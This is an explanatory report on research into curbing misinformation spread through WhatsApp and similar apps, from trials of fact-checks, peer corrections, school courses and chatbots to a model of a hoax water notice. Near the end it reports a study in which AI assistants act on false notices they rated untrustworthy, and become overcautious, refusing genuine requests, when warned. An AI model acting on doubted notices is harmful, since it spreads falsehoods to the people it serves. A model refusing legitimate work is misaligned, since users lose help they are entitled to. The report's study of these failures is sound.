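The researchers also wanted to know whether people were obeying the lockdown. Asking directly invites false answers, so they used a list experiment, which estimates how common an activity is without revealing who did it. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities and reported how many they had done in the past three days, but not which ones. The others saw the same four plus a fifth, visiting a friend or relative outside the home. Because respondents were assigned a list at random, both groups should have done the harmless activities equally often, and any difference between their averages must come from the visits. If the averages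 were 2.00 and 2.37, for example, 37% of people had visited someone.

The estimate was 37% among people still waiting for the message and 30 percentage points lower, at 7%, among those who had received it.

The method protects privacy but makes the estimate less precise, because people differ a lot in how many harmless things they do. A rough calculation from the published significance levels suggests that the true fall could be anywhere from a few points to more than 50. Only 864 people responded, about 2% of subscribers in the first week and 1% in the second. They had chosen to hear from a human rights group and then to answer the survey, so they may have been unusually ready to follow the group's advice. The survey came three days after the message, too soon to show whether the effect lasted.

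Sending the messages cost little because Kubatana already had its lists, but it meant sending three messages a week instead of the usual one. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation, and half as many people answered the second survey as the first.

A larger trial in South Africa tested whether regular fact-checks teach people to recognise falsehoods that the fact-checks never mentioned. The researchers enrolled 8,947 people through Facebook adverts from October 2020. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* describes how the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent participants three fact-checks every two weeks for six months, while a comparison group received nothing. Some recipients got one sentence per claim with a link to the full article. Others got a podcast of six to eight minutes, a shorter cut of it, or a version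 in which the hosts sympathised with listeners whose worry for their families might mislead them. Most recipients also got monthly quizzes that paid more for correct answers about the fact-checks.

At the end, participants judged true and false stories that Africa Check had not covered. Those who got the text messages were better at telling them apart by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. Those who got the sympathetic podcast were better by 0.14, and the two ordinary podcasts had no significant effect. Across all four formats the gain was 0.06, because participants doubted false stories more while their belief in true ones changed little.

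The text messages probably worked because participants read the verdict in the message, since they opened only about 11% of the links. People in the text and sympathetic podcast groups also said they shared less of what they saw on social media. They didn't report checking claims more often, and they got their news from the same places as before.

These gains depended on the payments. People who received the fact-checks but whose quizzes were about popular culture showed little improvement. About half of those who enrolled, 4,543 people, reached the final survey, and they were a keen group who had taken 88% of the quizzes on average. The survey took place as the fact-checks ended, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasted without them.

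Tipline users already doubt the messages they send in, so a reply may change their beliefs less than a fact-check sent to everybody would, though it could determine whether they pass the message on. A trial could test this by replying promptly to some users, chosen at random, and delaying replies to the others, as Kubatana did with its lists. No such trial seems to exist. The evidence for tiplines comes from observation and modelling. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, for example, cites earlier work suggesting that a small group of users who verify content could reduce misinformation across India's WhatsApp networks.

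### Corrections from other group members

In a closed group, only members can reply to a false message. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!*, tested such replies in an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, varying how much evidence the reply contained. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the casual remark in the title worked about as well as a correction based on a credible fact-check. How often members reply may therefore matter more than how thorough their replies are.

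*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that found smaller effects. In March 2021, 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw a short comment debunking four of the false posts, others saw the same comment with a link to a news organisation's fact-check, and the rest saw no comments. Participants rated each post's accuracy, and their willingness to share it, from 0 to 3.

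The comments lowered belief and willingness to share by between 1% and 12%, depending on the country and the type of comment. Only comments with links had a statistically significant effect, and only in India. Links didn't significantly improve comments overall, although participants could see the fact-check's headline and source in the preview. Corrections also had no effect on uncorrected posts. The British participants believed so little of the false material beforehand that corrections could barely lower their belief. Corrections would have more room to reduce belief in a more believable falsehood, such as a false notice about tap water.

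The effect on a cascade depends on how often people reply. If somebody replied in every Northgate group and this cut forwarding by 10%, the reproduction number would fall from 0.80 to 0.72, and the notice would reach about 3.6 groups on average instead of five. But members challenged only two of 275 false items in the donated groups that Garimella and colleagues studied. At that rate, the notice would still reach an average of 4.99 groups.

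*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (Pasquetto and colleagues, 2020), a study in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, found that people regarded sharing corrections in chats as stressful and unusual, and that only the highly motivated did it. A chatbot that drafts well-sourced replies would do little to change this, because people would still have to share the correction.

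In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found that people passed on debunking messages more often when they came from someone close to them or someone who shared their politics. Voice messages attracted more interest and corrected beliefs better than text or images. The Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, notes that the advantage of voice may be specific to India and Pakistan, since the researchers couldn't compare formats in Nigeria.

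In Northgate, the mother whose sister works for the water company could record a ten-second spoken correction, and parents who know her could forward it to their own groups. It would then have the same advantage as the hoax, a familiar name at the top of the message.

### Teaching people to recognise falsehoods

Training is meant to prepare people before a false message arrives, so it could help even where nobody replies with a correction. Media-literacy training teaches people how to check sources. Prebunking, also called inoculation, warns them about a manipulation technique and shows them a weak example of it.

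Short courses have a poor record outside rich countries. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person media-literacy teaching in a trial with 1,224 participants in India during the 2019 election. The teaching didn't significantly improve people's ability to identify false stories, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that suited their views.

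Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues suspected that an hour of training was too little. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), they worked with a state government agency in Bihar to run a trial with 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In some villages, students had four 90-minute classes on judging health claims and sources, spread over 14 weeks with homework in between. Students in the comparison villages took classes in conversational English, so both groups had a teacher, a timetable and an official course.

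Students who took the misinformation course were better at judging what was true and what to share by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile of the comparison group. Four months later, the researchers surveyed 2,059 of the students again and still found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. These students were also better at judging political news, which the course did not cover. Their parents improved too, apparently by learning from their children.

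This is the best evidence that training can last, and the parents' improvement suggests that its benefits can spread through families, which also spread rumours. But only one in ten of the students owned a mobile phone. The course taught them to judge claims, but they might still forward an urgent message without pausing. It also had no overall effect on their willingness to act against misinformation, although boys became more willing.

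Even successful training can do harm if it makes people doubt everything. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to different conditions, some of which included a short video showing how people could use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from genuine news.

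*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested a "playbook" training that did not lower average belief in true claims. The study used a language model to find the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. It then taught these strategies to some of 749 American adults and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Participants rated 20 claims, seven of them true. Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 in all five groups.

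On average, the training didn't significantly improve discernment either. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than in the group without training, but with about 150 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects about twice that size or larger. For claims on subjects that participants found unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.80. There was practically no gain on familiar subjects.

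The AI personas that stood in for human readers in the same project widened their gap by 1.29 points after the same training, more than five times the average increase among humans. Someone who relied on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the training's benefit.

The reminder may explain why the playbook didn't cause general doubt. When the researchers taught a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strategies without the reminder, its personas believed true claims less and false claims about as much as before. A genuine boil-water notice also invokes authority and causes alarm, so someone who has learned to distrust both would reject a real warning along with the Northgate hoax.

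General doubt is especially harmful where real notices outnumber false ones. Suppose 1,000 Northgate residents receive nine real notices for each false one, and a video makes them 5 percentage points less likely to believe any notice. Fifty fewer people would believe the false notice, but 50 more would ignore each of the nine real ones, adding up to 450 more ignored notices.

### Asking an AI

Someone who doubts a message can now ask a chatbot about it without embarrassing anyone. They might use a general chatbot, a specialised fact-checking one or an assistant that reads messages and acts on them.

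In an early trial of a general chatbot, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw verdicts by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and in false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's verdicts didn't widen the gap, even though the model correctly rejected 90% of the false headlines.

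The model did worst on the true headlines, confirming only three of the 20, wrongly labelling four false and giving an uncertain verdict on the rest. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that received an uncertain verdict rose by about 9 points, perhaps because readers took a failure to reject a claim as mild support. These results rest on very few headlines, and current models are far more capable. But a chatbot asked about the Northgate notice is still likely to give an uncertain answer if the water company hasn't published anything about it.

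Later systems did better while people were using them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Costello and colleagues, whose chatbot cut belief in conspiracy theories by 22% by responding to people's own reasons for believing them. The effect disappeared when the chatbot argued without giving evidence. Rani and colleagues gave 67 people a similar chatbot, which could search the web, and followed them for a month as they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real.

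The 67 participants' accuracy improved by 21% while they were talking to the chatbot. When they judged new items alone in the fourth week, they were 15.3% less accurate than at the start. This suggests that they had been relying on the chatbot instead of learning from it. However, the group was small, and the decline is relative to their own earlier scores, so boredom with the task could account for part of it.

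A bigger trial supports the first half of that account more firmly than the second. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. These mislead in the same way as last spring's boil-water notice forwarded as a new one. Some participants received no help, while others received links, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot that asked about the picture, the evidence and the source before giving a verdict.

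The chatbot improved discernment the most immediately afterward, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. All three kinds of help reduced willingness to share false claims by roughly 0.12, so a plain link did as well as a conversation on the outcome that matters most for spread. A week later, no group did better than the people who got no help, and the chatbot group did worse. In India, that group did worse even on claims the chatbot had never discussed.

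A resident who asks a chatbot about a false local notice may need only a correct answer at the time, not a lasting skill. The more serious limits are that people must think to ask and the chatbot must have local information to consult.

AI assistants that read messages and carry out tasks might also act on false notices themselves. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same invented organisation. Much like false local notices, 117 of the false ones concerned schedules, locations or procedures. The rest asked for payments or login details. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice with simulated tools, such as one for sending messages.

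The models often acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of the five, acted in 27% of cases where it had rated the notice 3 or lower, and the worst model acted in 99%. Four of the five were small open-weight models, and the user's request pushed all of them towards acting. An assistant that behaved this way in Northgate could forward the notice to the building group while rating it doubtful, much as people share warnings just in case.

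Making the models rate credibility reduced harmful actions, which rose by an average of 15 percentage points without that step. Adding a warning about misinformation reduced them further in four of the five models, but the models also carried out fewer genuine requests, a tradeoff similar to that of the Canadian videos. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, harmful actions fell from 29% to 7% of false notices, while correct responses fell from 89% to 48% of genuine notices.

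### Which measures have the best evidence

The ranking below puts randomised trials in everyday settings above online surveys, and larger or longer-lasting effects above smaller ones. The trials measured different things, so the effects are only roughly comparable. SD stands for standard deviations.

| Rank | Measure | Trial | Effect | Duration | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School course | Amar and colleagues: 13,500 students in 583 villages | Discernment up 0.32 SD | Still 0.26 SD after four months | Six hours of teaching per student, with government support |
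| 2 | Regular fact-checks on WhatsApp | J-PAL: 8,947 people enrolled | Discernment up 0.12 SD with text messages | Unknown after the messages stopped | Professional fact-checkers and paid quizzes |
| 3 | Message from a trusted group | Bowles and colleagues: 27,000 subscribers, 864 answers | Knowledge up 0.26 SD; lockdown visits down 30 points | Measured after three days | An existing subscriber list |
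| 4 | Replies by other users | Altay and colleagues: 3,000 people online | Belief and sharing down 1–12%, mostly not significant | Measured at once | Someone willing to reply |
| 5 | Fact-checking chatbot | Jaidka and colleagues: about 2,200 people online | Discernment up 0.1 SD | Gone after a week | A chatbot and a user who thinks to ask |
| 6 | Lesson on persuasion strategies | *A misinformation playbook*: 749 people online | No significant average gain; some gain on unfamiliar subjects | Measured at once | A short online lesson |
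| 7 | Video about what AI can fake | Tulin and colleagues: 897 people online | More doubt, no better discernment | Measured at once | A short video |

None of these trials calculated the cost per false belief prevented, which would allow a fairer comparison. A course that needs six hours of teaching per student may still be good value if its effect lasts for years, but nobody measured effects for longer than four months.

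For the Northgate notice, the order is nearly reversed. A school course helps only residents who have already taken it, and a fortnightly fact-check will probably miss a notice that expires on Friday. A neighbour's reply has weaker evidence behind it but can appear within a minute. The method in the Zimbabwean trial falls in between, because a water company with a customer list on WhatsApp could send a denial as quickly as Kubatana sent its messages.

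### Answering a notice within hours

How much a denial can prevent depends mainly on how far the notice has already spread. In the branching model, the number of groups reached at step n is Rⁿ, and the groups still to come number:

Rⁿ × R / (1 − R)

The table assumes that R is again 0.8 and that each step takes an hour. It shows the share of total reach that a denial would prevent by stopping all further forwarding, or by cutting it by 10%, which is near the top of the range Altay and colleagues found for replies.

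| Denial arrives after | Reach prevented if all forwarding stops | Reach prevented if forwarding falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 15% |
| 6 hours | 21% | 7% |
| 12 hours | 5% | 2% |
| 24 hours | Less than 1% | About 0.1% |

On these invented figures, a weak denial after one hour prevents more than a perfect one after six. If each step took a day instead of an hour, a denial the next morning would come in plenty of time. The model counts groups that receive the notice, not people who read it, so it understates the value of a late denial to residents who open the chat the next morning and see both messages.

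Mississippi published its warning about the fake traffic notices half an hour after a complaint, which suggests that an organisation can respond quickly once it knows about a fake. A water company that routinely tests its supply might only need to check its records. The delay comes earlier, while the notice is in closed groups that the company can't see. A number that residents can message to ask whether a notice is real might therefore help more than a better press release, because the company would also learn of the rumour from their questions.

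It is less clear whether a denial must come from an official body. *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively* compared corrections by the World Health Organization with corrections by ordinary Facebook users, placed before or after a false post, in an experiment with 1,596 people in May 2020. Altay and colleagues report that both sources had similar effects. In a survey, though, a stranger's reply and a health agency's statement are both only text on a screen. Metro Bank's customers already doubted the bank, so a denial from somebody in their own community might have reached them better.

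A denial can also lose its effect when the falsehood returns. *One Dose Is Not Enough* showed participants ten coronavirus myths, then the World Health Organization's corrections, and found that a correction helped less if misinformation followed it. A hoaxer with a language model could easily exploit this by sending a second notice on Wednesday that calls the company's denial a fake. The company would then have to repeat its denial, and Kubatana's subscribers showed signs of tiring after only two weeks of extra messages.

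WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow denials as well as hoaxes. A short denial, such as "Northgate's water is safe, no need to boil", avoids these limits because people can retype it or read it aloud. The South African results also support brevity, since single sentences did at least as well as most of the podcasts.

Emergency alerts can reach members of closed groups without going through the groups. Britain's alerts use cell broadcast, in which mobile masts send a message to every compatible phone in a chosen area. The sender doesn't need phone numbers, and nobody has to forward the message. Britain reserves the system for danger to life, so it is unlikely to use it to tell people that their water is safe. People would also learn to ignore the alerts if they were frequent.

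An alert's usefulness depends on the organisation that sends it. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. About 13 minutes later, it said on social media that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. People who received the alert but didn't follow the agency online went about 25 minutes longer without an official correction.
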